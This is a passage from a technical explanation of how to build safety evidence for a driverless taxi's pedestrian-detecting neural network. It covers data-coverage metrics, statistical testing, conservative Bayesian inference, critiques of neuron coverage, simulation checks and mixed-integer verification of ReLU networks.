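Data can cover every combination of driving conditions only if the list of conditions is short, because the number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) proposed measuring k-projection coverage instead in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*. This is the share of all combinations of k conditions that a data set contains. With k = 2, developers count pairs, such as "rainy and night".

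The nn-dependability-kit includes a tool for this, which Cheng and colleagues demonstrate with five categories of conditions.

| Category | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Cloudy, rainy, sunny | 3 |
| Time | Day, night | 2 |
| Lane | Inner, outer | 2 |
| Curvature | Straight, left bend, right bend | 3 |
| Surface | Dry, wet | 2 |

There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 full combinations. The data set has six photographs of one place on the A9 motorway near Munich, each showing a different combination, so it covers 6 of the 72, or 8.3 percent.

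To count the possible pairs, multiply the sizes of every two categories and add the results.

| | Time (2) | Lane (2) | Curvature (3) | Surface (2) | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (3) | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 27 |
| Time (2) | | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Lane (2) | | | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Curvature (3) | | | | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | | | | 57 |

Every image contains ten pairs, one for each product in the table. The six images contain 60 pairs in total, but many are repeated, and the tool finds 32 different ones. Pair coverage is therefore 32/57, or 56 percent. The tool then proposes the most useful image to collect next, a cloudy night on a dry right-hand bend in the inner lane. Seven of that image's ten pairs are new, so coverage would rise to 39/57, or 68 percent.

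The advantage of covering pairs of values rather than full combinations grows with the number of categories. If each of n categories has two values, there are 2ⁿ full combinations and 2n(n − 1) pairs, because there are n(n − 1)/2 ways to choose two categories and four pairs of values for each choice.

| Categories | Full combinations | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 180 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 760 |
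| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 3,120 |

Each new category doubles the number of full combinations but adds only four pairs for every category already on the list. Cheng and colleagues expect that real projects can easily reach 40 categories. Triples grow faster than pairs, but still far more slowly than full combinations. Twenty categories with three values each have about 3.5 billion full combinations, 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The 2018 paper prints 10,260 triples, which does not match its own formula.)

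### Constraints, weights and computing time

Some combinations are impossible, such as sunny weather at night. Developers can enter this as a constraint, which removes 12 of the 72 full combinations and one of the 57 pairs. Without this constraint, the score could never reach 100 percent. But a wrong constraint hides gaps in the data. For example, someone might exclude "sunny and wet" because the sun dries the road, and the score would then not show that images of low sun glaring off wet asphalt after a shower were missing.

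Cheng and colleagues also allow experts to give each value a weight according to its importance. The number of images required for a pair is the product of its two weights. If rain has weight 3, night has weight 2 and everything else has weight 1, the data set needs six images of rainy nights and three of rain on a left bend. The score becomes:

coverage = Σ min(images of the pair, images required) ÷ Σ images required

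A seventh image of a rainy night does not increase that pair's contribution. These weights raise the denominator in the motorway example from 57 to 87.

The same paper shows that, for full combinations, the number of images needed grows exponentially with the number of categories. Computing the exact score under constraints is then #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. For a fixed k, the number of images grows only polynomially, and so does the time to compute the score if there are no constraints. With constraints, the problem is in the class NP, because a solver has to check for each pair or triple whether any permitted combination contains it.

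Choosing new images can be harder than computing the score. For k = 1 without constraints, a simple algorithm finds the smallest set of images that completes the coverage. For k = 3, even deciding whether one new image could raise the score by a given amount is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Cheng and colleagues therefore express the search for the next image as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, which commercial solvers often handle well. Picking the best image each time does not guarantee the smallest data set.

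### What full pair coverage can miss

Nine well-chosen images can cover all 57 pairs in the motorway example. The five categories also form 134 triples, and each image contains ten of them, so nine images must miss at least 44. One of the missing triples could be a left bend on a rainy night, where the headlights point away from the inside of the bend and rain blurs the image. Pair coverage could still be 100 percent, because the data could include rainy nights on straight roads, rainy left bends by day and dry left bends at night.

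Developers can raise k to 3 or add dangerous triples by hand. A stricter option is to require data for every full combination of conditions that is physically possible and relevant to safety. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The laws of motion ruled out about 60 percent of the combinations. That network has only five inputs, all well defined, while a street has far more conditions, and few physical laws limit how they combine.

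Coverage also doesn't measure a network's error rate. In their 2018 demonstration, Cheng and colleagues started with five images and six categories, and their tool generated six more images to cover the remaining pairs. The resulting 11 images had 100 percent pair coverage, but a network that made random mistakes on one image in ten would still get all 11 right about 31 percent of the time.

The most serious weakness is that the score depends on who wrote the list of categories. The motorway list has no category for pedestrians, so a data set could contain all 57 pairs but no pedestrians. A team that deleted curvature from the list would have only 30 pairs to cover. The 2018 paper itself describes the experts' criteria as "incomplete".

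Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, but developers can search systematically for gaps. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest a hazard analysis in which engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data, which might help them identify a gap such as "no pedestrians at night". The results depend on the engineers' experience. Developers will discover some conditions only after release and will then have to add them to the list.

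The labels on the images can also be wrong. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, assume that every image already has a label for each condition. Developers can save work by taking the weather from an online service and the road type from a public map, but *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) warns that this information may be less accurate than information from the recordings. If the service reports rain across the city but the recorded street is dry, the tool will count images of that street as rainy.

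Defenders of the measure can accept all of these objections, because Cheng and colleagues claim only "a relative form of completeness" for it. They present it as an alternative to driving as many kilometres as possible, which produces repetitive recordings. A list of missing pairs is useful for planning the next recording trip. In a safety case, the coverage report can support the claim "The data contain every possible pair of the listed conditions", but not G7, "The data cover all operating scenarios". The case also needs separate claims about the list of conditions, the dangerous triples and the number of examples.

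### How often each condition occurs

A data set can contain every driving condition but in the wrong proportions. Suppose the taxi's detector fails in 1 of 100 encounters on rainy nights and in 1 of 10,000 otherwise. If rainy nights make up 1 percent of the test encounters, the developers will measure about 1 failure in 5,000, well within the limit of 1 in 1,000. If rainy nights make up 10 percent of encounters on the road, the real rate is about 1 in 920, and the detector does not meet its requirement. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the general point that performance requirements depend on the distribution of inputs, so developers need to sample their data from a validated operational design domain.

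Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, tested whether simulated aircraft encounters had realistic proportions. They used two measures of the difference between the target shares p and the shares q in the data:

- Kullback–Leibler divergence: Σ p × ln(p/q)
- Cramér's V: √(Σ (q − p)²/p)

The divergence and Cramér's V are both zero if the shares match. The altitude differences between the two aircraft filled about 90 percent of the possible intervals, but most of the encounters were at nearly equal altitudes. The divergence was 1.04, and Stefani and colleagues treat 0.5 or more as a failure. However, Cramér's V was 0.17, which they class as good.

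For the taxi's test set, the measures disagree in the opposite direction. On Stefani and colleagues' scale, the divergence of 0.14 is good and the Cramér's V of 0.30 is poor. They require acceptable values on both, so they would reject this test set. But their thresholds come from general statistical practice and are not directly connected to risk. They also based their target shares on expert judgement, because the paper was meant to demonstrate the method.

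The taxi's developers would do better to collect far more rainy nights than a normal week of driving would provide, measure the failure rate on those nights separately, and then weight each condition's failure rate by its share of driving. In the example, the overall rate is 0.1 × 1/100 + 0.9 × 1/10,000. The weighting keeps the extra rainy nights from distorting this rate. The developers still need evidence that rainy nights make up 10 percent of driving, perhaps from weather records and trip logs.

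### Keeping test data separate

A network may do well on a test image because it trained on one that was almost the same. Neighbouring video frames from the taxi's camera, for example, show the same pedestrian from positions only 1.4 metres apart. If the developers divide the frames between the training and test sets at random, many neighbouring frames will end up in different sets.

Separating whole recordings is not enough if the cars drove down the same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public data sets for training networks that draw road maps from sensor data. Many places appeared in both the training and test sets, and the networks' scores dropped significantly once the researchers separated the sets by location. The taxi's developers should therefore split their data by street as well as by drive, and search for any near-identical images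 that remain.

Besides the training and test sets, developers need a development set for choosing between versions of the network. If they tried fifty versions on the test set and kept the best, its score would be partly due to luck.

Public data sets often come without evidence for this part of the argument. Abbaspour and colleagues looked for evidence of separation in the papers that introduced three well-known sets, and found partial evidence for KITTI and none for nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset. The missing evidence does not prove overlap, but developers who use these sets have to check for it.

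### Synthetic images as evidence

Simulators and image generators can supply data for situations that are dangerous or expensive to record, such as a child running in front of the car at night. *SSP* (2026) uses synthetic video to add rare events, simulation to reproduce them under controlled conditions, and test-track recordings to confirm the result with real cameras and vehicles. Typical defects in generated video include jumps from one image to the next and objects that change shape or identity.

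Synthetic images are easier to justify in training than in testing, because a good test on real images may expose anything wrong the network learned from them. When synthetic images are part of the test, the safety case needs evidence that the network would behave the same way in the real situation. Abbaspour and colleagues propose adding simulated shadows to the test data and describe the outcome as objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements in extreme conditions. Without a comparison with real shadows, the outcome only shows how the system handles simulated ones.

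Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* that checking whether a network gives the same output for a real scene and its synthetic copy is not enough, because the network may reach that output for different reasons. For example, a steering network might follow the lane markings in the photograph but an artefact in the sky in the synthetic copy.

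The researchers tested three networks, one for steering, one for finding the drivable area and one for finding lane lines, on KITTI scenes and synthetic versions of them from ten image generators. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount, and mapped where in the image the change fell. They then compared the maps for the real and synthetic versions. Similar appearance and similar outputs did not reliably predict whether the maps matched. The method also detected a difference that the researchers had planted and that did not show in the outputs.

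The maps are approximate, and none of the three networks detects pedestrians. Safaei and colleagues call their method a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. It could help the taxi's developers decide which synthetic scenes to trust to some degree, but they should still report coverage separately for real and synthetic images. Otherwise they could report covering "100 percent of pairs" even if every rainy night in the test set came from a simulator.

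## Testing the network

To show that the taxi's pedestrian detector is safe, the developers need reliable labels and a realistic mix of driving conditions. They also have to count the right errors and run enough tests.

### Which errors to count

The usual score for a network is its accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. If one image in a hundred contains a pedestrian, a network that never reports a pedestrian is 99 percent accurate. Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, although missing a pedestrian may be fatal and a false alarm usually only makes the taxi brake unnecessarily.

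In *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, Cheng and colleagues proposed weighting errors by their danger. More plus signs mean a more dangerous error.

| Actual object | Taken for a pedestrian | Taken for a vehicle | Taken for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Correct | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | Correct | +++ |
| Background | + | + | Correct |

Mistaking a pedestrian for background is the worst error, because the car then has no reason to brake and the person has no protection. A team still has to turn the plus signs into numerical weights. If one network raises ten false alarms in a test and another misses five pedestrians, weights of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss give the first network 10 penalty points and the second 20, even though the second makes fewer errors. With a single score, avoiding four false alarms also offsets one missed pedestrian, so the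 taxi's safety case should set separate limits for misses and false alarms.

In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) counted harmful and harmless failures separately. They trained a small network to move a simulated robot towards a goal past a moving obstacle, then ran 100,000 tests. The robot succeeded in 90.35 percent of them, failed harmlessly in 4.18 percent and hit the obstacle in 5.47 percent. All the collisions happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away, out of a maximum of 50. Based on these tests, the robot would be expected to have no collisions if its goals were always within 30 inches, and to collide in about 14 percent of runs if they were spread evenly between 30 and 50 inches.

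O'Brien and colleagues made such predictions by weighting each region's failure rate according to how often the region would occur in operation, as the taxi's developers do for rainy nights. They report accurate predictions for new conditions. But three numbers fully described the robot's situation, and the method does not yet cover images, in which countless pixel patterns can show the same thing.

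The danger of a miss also depends on its timing. In the model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), perception failures in some braking states led only to serious accidents, and failures in others only to minor ones. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a test in night-time rain in which the detector's confidence rose and then dropped, and classifies the result as unsafe. The taxi's requirement of three detections in a row is more likely to expose such a drop than an average over separate images.

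A safety case can directly use test results for each driving condition. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adds up the rates of hazardous misperception in eight groups of conditions and leaves out two groups that the operational design domain excludes. It conservatively assumes that every hazardous misperception leads to a crash. As with any limit on the domain, the car has to recognise the excluded conditions.

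### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the network fails in a share p of its encounters with pedestrians. The probability of no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when p is 3/n and lower when p is higher. After n encounters without a failure, the developers can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free encounters needed | Driving needed, at one encounter per 1,000 km |
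|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 million km |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 million km |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 300 million km |

With the radar, the taxi's network has to meet only the first rate instead of the last, which cuts the network's testing by 99 percent. But the developers also have to show that the radar catches 99 of every 100 pedestrians the network misses, as they assumed. By the same calculation, this takes 299 pedestrians whom the network missed and the radar caught. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, collecting 299 misses takes about 300,000 encounters, as many as in the last row. The radar reduces the total testing only if the developers can cause such misses on purpose, for example with dark coats on wet nights, and can argue that the radar would do as well on other misses.

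A good network can fail the test by bad luck. A network that fails in 1 encounter out of 2,000 has half the failure rate that the requirement allows, but only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a failure. If the developers want to allow one failure, they need about 4,740 encounters, and they have to decide this before the test. If they keep extending the test until the result is good enough, they can no longer claim 95 percent confidence. If they change the network after a failure, they need new encounters to test it.

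The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If a tenth of 3,000 encounters took place on rainy nights, the developers have 300 for that condition and can claim only a failure rate below 1 in 100 for it. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of twenty conditions, they would need about 60,000 encounters in total.

The test distances become impractical for fatal accidents. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites a calculation for a type of road with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Demonstrating an improvement there would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. At the existing rate, ten fatal accidents would be expected over that distance, so an automated fleet could have up to four and still be significantly better.

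### When tests are not independent

Successive video images mostly repeat the same test. Suppose the developers film 300 pedestrians and take ten images of each. If they treat the 3,000 images as independent trials and find no errors, they might claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000. But the ten images of each person are nearly the same, so the number of independent trials is closer to 300, which supports only a claim of below 1 in 100.

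Whole encounters can also depend on each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews why software failures often cluster. The inputs that make a system fail tend to lie close together, and a system moving through its surroundings can enter a region of such inputs and stay there for a while. For instance, a taxi that turns into a street with low sun may miss several pedestrians in a row. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely.

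Salako and Zhao then calculated how much the assumption of independence matters. Sometimes the assumption still leads to a cautious conclusion, but in other cases it makes the assessor too confident. They also found cases in which a test without failures gives less confidence than a test with some. A possible explanation is that a system whose failures come in long streaks may also start with a long streak of successes, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in streaks.

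The taxi's developers should therefore spread their test encounters over many days, streets and vehicles. They should not count a hundred encounters from one wet evening on one street as a hundred independent trials unless they have evidence that the shared conditions made no difference.

### Linking test results to a GSN case

Developers may have evidence about a network before they test it, such as the quality of its training. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, combine this evidence with operational data in a GSN case. The main elements are:

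- **Goal G1:** The network is sufficiently safe.
  - **Strategy S1:** Argument over all safety-related properties.
    - **Goal G2:** The network's failure probability is below the required limit, with a stated confidence.
      - **Strategy S2:** Conservative Bayesian inference.
        - **Goal G5:** The assumptions behind the inference are acceptable.
        - **Goal G6:** The prior knowledge about the failure probability is sound.
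    - **Goal G3**, undeveloped: The network has the other necessary properties, such as interpretability.

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as test results arrive. Ordinarily, the assessor has to say how likely every possible failure rate is, which nobody can fully justify. In the conservative version, the assessor can state only, for example, that they are 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The method then calculates the confidence from the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement.

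For a test without failures, the result is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Here b is the failure rate the developers have to rule out, ε is the better rate they hope to have achieved, and θ is the assessor's confidence before the test that they have achieved it. For the taxi, b is 1 in 1,000. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and θ is 90 percent, the developers need 830 failure-free encounters to reach 95 percent confidence. With the same ε and a θ of 50 percent, they need 3,270, slightly more than the simple calculation gives.

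The case is therefore only as strong as the support for G6. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking θ and ε partly from proofs that small changes to an input do not change the network's output. In their example, inputs lie along a line. If the output is proven constant within stretches that cover 99 percent of the line, and is correct in each stretch, the network can be wrong on at most 1 percent of evenly spread inputs. Camera images vary in far too many ways for such proofs to cover most of them. For other kinds of development work, Zhao and colleagues say that linking the work numerically to the failure rate is an open challenge, and they expect to need expert judgement.

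Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the approach further in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They estimate how robust a network is in different parts of the input space and weight each estimate by how often inputs from that part occur in operation. They also show how to break down a whole system's safety target into targets for its networks. Their case studies involved underwater and ground robots, so the approach still needs a trial on a car's perception system.

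Later work also cast doubt on one of the assumptions under G5. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues expected dependence between tests to have a negligible effect when failures are rare, but asked for further study. Salako and Zhao's results show that an assessor cannot simply assume the effect is negligible.

Poor records can make an assessor overconfident as well. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. If the log records only that one failure occurred, enough later successes restore the assessor's confidence. But if the log also records the type of failure, the most cautious confidence can drop to zero and stay there.

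This happens because a sceptic may believe that sufficiently reliable software would make only one type of error, so a single error of the other type proves to them that the software is not reliable enough. The less detailed log doesn't record the type of error, so it gives a more favourable result. An assessor can avoid the permanent zero by showing beforehand that even very good software occasionally makes both types of error. For the taxi, the developers should at least record whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm.

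### Robustness scores and heat maps

Since measuring a low failure rate takes so many tests, developers also look for signs of a sound network that are easier to measure. The 2018 paper on dependability metrics proposed several, and the nn-dependability-kit implements some of them.

| Metric | Calculation | Example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation loss | Largest fall in confidence under a set of image changes, averaged over the images | From 100% to 16.6% for one traffic sign | The network copes with known disturbances |
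| Interpretation precision | Sensitive positions on the object ÷ all sensitive positions | 5/9 | Engineers understand the network's decisions |
| Occlusion sensitivity | Sensitive positions on the object ÷ all positions on the object | 5/30 | Engineers understand the network's decisions |
| Neuron k-activation | On-off patterns of k neurons that occurred ÷ all such patterns | 130,560 patterns for pairs in a layer of 256 neurons | The data exercise the network thoroughly |

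Cheng and colleagues described a validated set of metrics as a future goal. They did not report whether networks with better scores fail less often on the road.

If c(x) is the network's confidence in the correct answer for image x, and T₁, T₂ and so on are the changes to the image, then:

perturbation loss = average over all images of minᵢ [c(Tᵢ(x)) − c(x)]

The result is normally negative, and closer to zero is better. Cheng and colleagues used the kit to change a photograph of an "end of no overtaking zone" sign in seven ways. Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to each pixel, reduced the network's confidence from 100 to 16.6 percent and changed its answer. Over the whole data set, artificial haze and fog hardly affected the network. It did much worse with snow and with an FGSM attack, which calculates small pixel changes meant to mislead the network.

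Developers can use a bad score like this to identify what to fix. A good score is harder to interpret, since artificial fog may not affect a network the way real fog does. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard fog formula that reproduced a simulator's foggy images fairly well, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Here the formula made the network look worse than it was, but another formula could make a network look better than it is. Claim G11 in the kit's diagram, that the network copes with known disturbances, therefore also needs evidence that the artificial disturbances have realistic effects.

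Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity both use a heat map, which engineers make by moving a small patch across the image and recording the network's confidence at each position. A position is "hot" if covering it makes the confidence fall below a chosen threshold. In one example, a pedestrian image has nine hot positions, and five are on the pedestrian, so the interpretation precision is 5/9, or 56 percent. The other four are in the background, so the network relies partly on the surroundings.

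The pedestrian in this example takes up thirty positions, so the occlusion sensitivity is 5/30, or 17 percent. A low value is better because it means the network still detects the person when the patch is in most of these positions. But all five hot positions are on the head, so the engineers should also test people whose heads are behind a road sign.

Heat maps can reveal that a network uses the wrong part of an image, but a good map is weak evidence of safety. The calculation starts from an object that the network has detected, so a missed pedestrian doesn't affect the score. The map also depends on the threshold and the size of the patch. If the network's confidence falls, the patch may be hiding something important, or such patches may have been rare in the training images.

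### Does neuron coverage predict failures?

Neuron k-activation applies the idea of k-projection coverage to neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs, and each pair has four on-off patterns, which gives the 130,560 patterns in the table. With k = 1, the metric amounts to ordinary neuron coverage, the share of neurons the tests activate.

*DeepXplore* (2017) popularised neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. In one experiment, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks. *DeepXplore* concludes that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of tests much better than code coverage does. But its comparison shows only that neuron coverage is harder to bring to 100 percent. Later studies mostly found that tests with higher neuron coverage do not find more failures.

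*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the early successes. The tools that raised coverage also searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make the network fail. That search, rather than the coverage, probably found the faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared several measures of coverage and robustness and found no useful link between the two.

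Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that tests generated to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects and looked less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined basic neuron coverage and several refinements and concluded that they are not good indicators of fault detection.

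The version of MC/DC for neurons did no better in a small experiment in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). The experiment compared 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images in a test set was −0.54, so sets with more of these images tended to have lower coverage. The experiment used only one network and one collection of small photographs, but its result does not support using the criterion as a successor to MC/DC.

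These studies have limits too. Several use adversarial examples as a stand-in for failures, but when a driverless taxi fails to detect a pedestrian, the cause will usually be more ordinary. They also provide little evidence about pairs or triples of neurons. Researchers still disagree about newer coverage criteria, and *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one of them. But in a safety case, the burden of proof is on the developer. Measuring neuron coverage may help a team notice that part of a network never becomes active in testing, but the team has no good grounds for presenting high coverage as evidence of a low failure rate.

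### Random driving, chosen scenarios and simulation

The industry usually tests chosen scenarios, often in a simulator, rather than trying to prove safety by distance driven alone. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither approach is always better at finding faults.

Suppose the taxi's developers can run 1,000 test encounters, either drawn at random from normal driving or divided into 50 for each of 20 scenarios. Suppose also that a fault affects a tenth of encounters on bends on rainy nights, and that such encounters make up only 0.1 percent of driving. Random testing would have about a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault, while 50 encounters in that scenario would have a chance above 99 percent. But if a fault affects 1 percent of encounters on straight roads by day, and these make up 60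 percent of driving, random testing will almost certainly reveal it, while 50 encounters in that scenario will have only about a 40 percent chance.

Finding many faults doesn't necessarily make a vehicle much safer. The 2025 paper mentions a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one fault that often causes failures may help more than fixing dozens of these.

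Simulation makes both kinds of testing cheaper, but its failure rates are useful only if they match those on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check for this and illustrate it with invented numbers. In their example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The developers want 95 percent confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but they get only 83 percent. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91 percent. The developers then improve the simulator and get 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9 percent), which just brings the confidence to the required 95 percent.

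Testers can run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate a near-miss rate between 2.69 and 2.98 percent, but this range applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are still compatible with any rate from about 1.8 to 5 percent. Zhao and colleagues warn that the road sample may be unrepresentative and that equal rates in simulation and on the road can come from different failures.

The check is also of little use for rare failures. The tolerance of 2 percentage points is twenty times the failure rate allowed for the taxi's network, which is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 500 real encounters would contain no failures about 60 percent of the time, so the developers could not tell a good simulator from one that never produces failures. For the taxi, simulation is better at finding faults than at proving a low failure rate. The developers can try to reproduce a simulated failure on a test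 track, but a million simulated successes are evidence of a low failure rate only if the simulator is accurate.

### Testing networks that drive

A steering network's errors on single images are a poor measure of whether it keeps the car in its lane. A large but brief error may have no effect, while a much smaller one that persists can push the car out of its lane. Ghalan and colleagues first judged their steering networks by the error on the worst single image. This rejected networks that drove well, so they switched to the average error along the route.

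The tests used four small networks trained in the CARLA simulator, two for a highway and two for a city road. On each road, one network trained only in clear conditions and the other also trained in fog, at night and in low sun. The car travelled at 20 miles per hour and could drift at most 2.19 feet from the centre of its lane. Each network drove three laps in each condition.

| Road | Training | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
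|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Highway | All four conditions | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| City | Clear only | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| City | All four conditions | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The network trained in clear conditions could handle fog on the highway but not on the city road, which has tighter corners. A test result from one type of road therefore does not carry over to another. A pass also does not show how close a network came to failing. In low sun on the city road, the network trained in all four conditions drifted 2.19 feet, the full amount allowed. Even if the three laps were independent, three passes would show only that the failure rate is below 63 percent.

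Each condition had only one strength in these drives, but real fog varies in density. Ghalan and colleagues blended clear and foggy images and used a mathematical method to find the worst mixture. For the city network trained in clear conditions, the computed steering error was 69 percent of the limit in full fog but slightly above the limit at 41 percent of full strength. In low sun, the computed error was 37 percent of the limit at full strength and 187 percent at an intermediate strength. A team that checked this error only at full strength would have passed the network, even though the error exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths.

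Ghalan and colleagues use these results to explain why the network left its lane on every lap in both conditions. The explanation is incomplete, because the network drove those laps with the disturbance at full strength, where the computed error was within the limit. The team has not yet driven the networks at the intermediate strengths and calls the evidence preliminary. A blend of a clear and a foggy photograph may also differ from real light fog. Still, the taxi's developers should test several strengths of each disturbance instead of assuming that the strongest is the worst.

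Test results also apply only to the particular trained network that was tested. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more networks for the city road in all four conditions, in two sizes and from different random starting values. These networks drove 83 laps under a stricter limit, and none of them passed. If the taxi's developers retrain their network, even on the same data, they cannot reuse the old test results without showing that the new network behaves the same way.

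## Proving properties of the network mathematically

Formal verification, unlike testing, covers every input in a range. Engineers state a property, which consists of a range of inputs and a rule for the outputs. A program called a verifier tries to prove that no input in the range breaks the rule. It finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input that breaks the rule), or runs out of time.

### Turning a neuron into constraints

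Activation functions make a neural network harder to verify. Without them, the network would only multiply by fixed weights and add, so its output would be a weighted sum of its inputs, which is easy to verify. For a ReLU neuron with weighted sum z and output h, the verifier has to handle two cases: h = z if z is positive, and h = 0 otherwise.

Engineers can describe both cases with linear constraints and a yes/no variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives these constraints for a neuron whose sum always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u:

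- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u × a
- h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth constraints leave only h = z. If a is 0, the first and third leave only h = 0. Engineers write such constraints for every neuron, add the input range, and use a standard optimisation program, or solver, to find the highest output that satisfies them all. A variant called the "big-M" encoding uses one large constant M in place of l and u. According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), it is the most widely used encoding for ReLU networks.

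The bounds l and u can come from interval analysis, which is also a verification method in its own right and takes little computation. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and computes the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, layer by layer. If a neuron's sum can never be positive, or never negative, only one case remains and the neuron needs no yes/no variable.

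### A two-neuron example

Suppose a tiny network suggests how fast a car should move left to overtake. Its only input, x, is how much faster the car is than the vehicle ahead, from −1 to 2 m/s. The network calculates:

- First neuron: h₁ = ReLU(x)
- Second neuron: h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)
- Leftward velocity in m/s: 2h₁ − 2h₂

The rule is that the leftward velocity must never exceed 3 m/s.

Interval analysis puts h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. Within these ranges, the output is highest when h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, which gives 4 m/s, so the analysis can't prove the rule. But h₁ is 2 only when x is 2, and then h₂ is 1. The bound is loose because interval analysis doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x.

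An exact method considers the cases separately.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible x | Leftward velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | 2x, so at most 2 |
| On | On | 1 to 2 | 2x − 2(x − 1) = 2 |
| Off | On | None | Impossible |

The true maximum is 2 m/s, and the rule holds.

A large network has too many cases for a solver to list, so the solver first lets each yes/no variable take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem much easier and gives an upper limit on the output. In the example, this limit is 2.67 m/s, which is low enough to prove the rule without splitting any cases. If the limit were too high, the solver would choose one neuron and calculate a new limit with it on and another with it off.

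The bounds l and u need to be tight. If the engineers had used −100 and 100 for both neurons, the first limit would have been 101 m/s. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) therefore run interval analysis before the solver. With this and other improvements to the encoding, their solver ran about a hundred times faster.

Engineers can also make interval analysis more precise by dividing the input range. For x from −1 to 1, from 1 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2, the analysis gives maximums of 2, 3 and 3 m/s, which is enough to prove the rule.

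### The highway motion predictor

In 2017, Cheng and colleagues used the exact method on their motorway networks, which have 84 inputs and output a probability distribution over sideways velocities and forward accelerations. When a vehicle is on the left, the mean leftward velocity must always stay below a limit.

The team checked that the training data contained no examples of the forbidden behaviour, then calculated the highest mean leftward velocity each network could output in that situation. The sizes in the table presumably give the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer.

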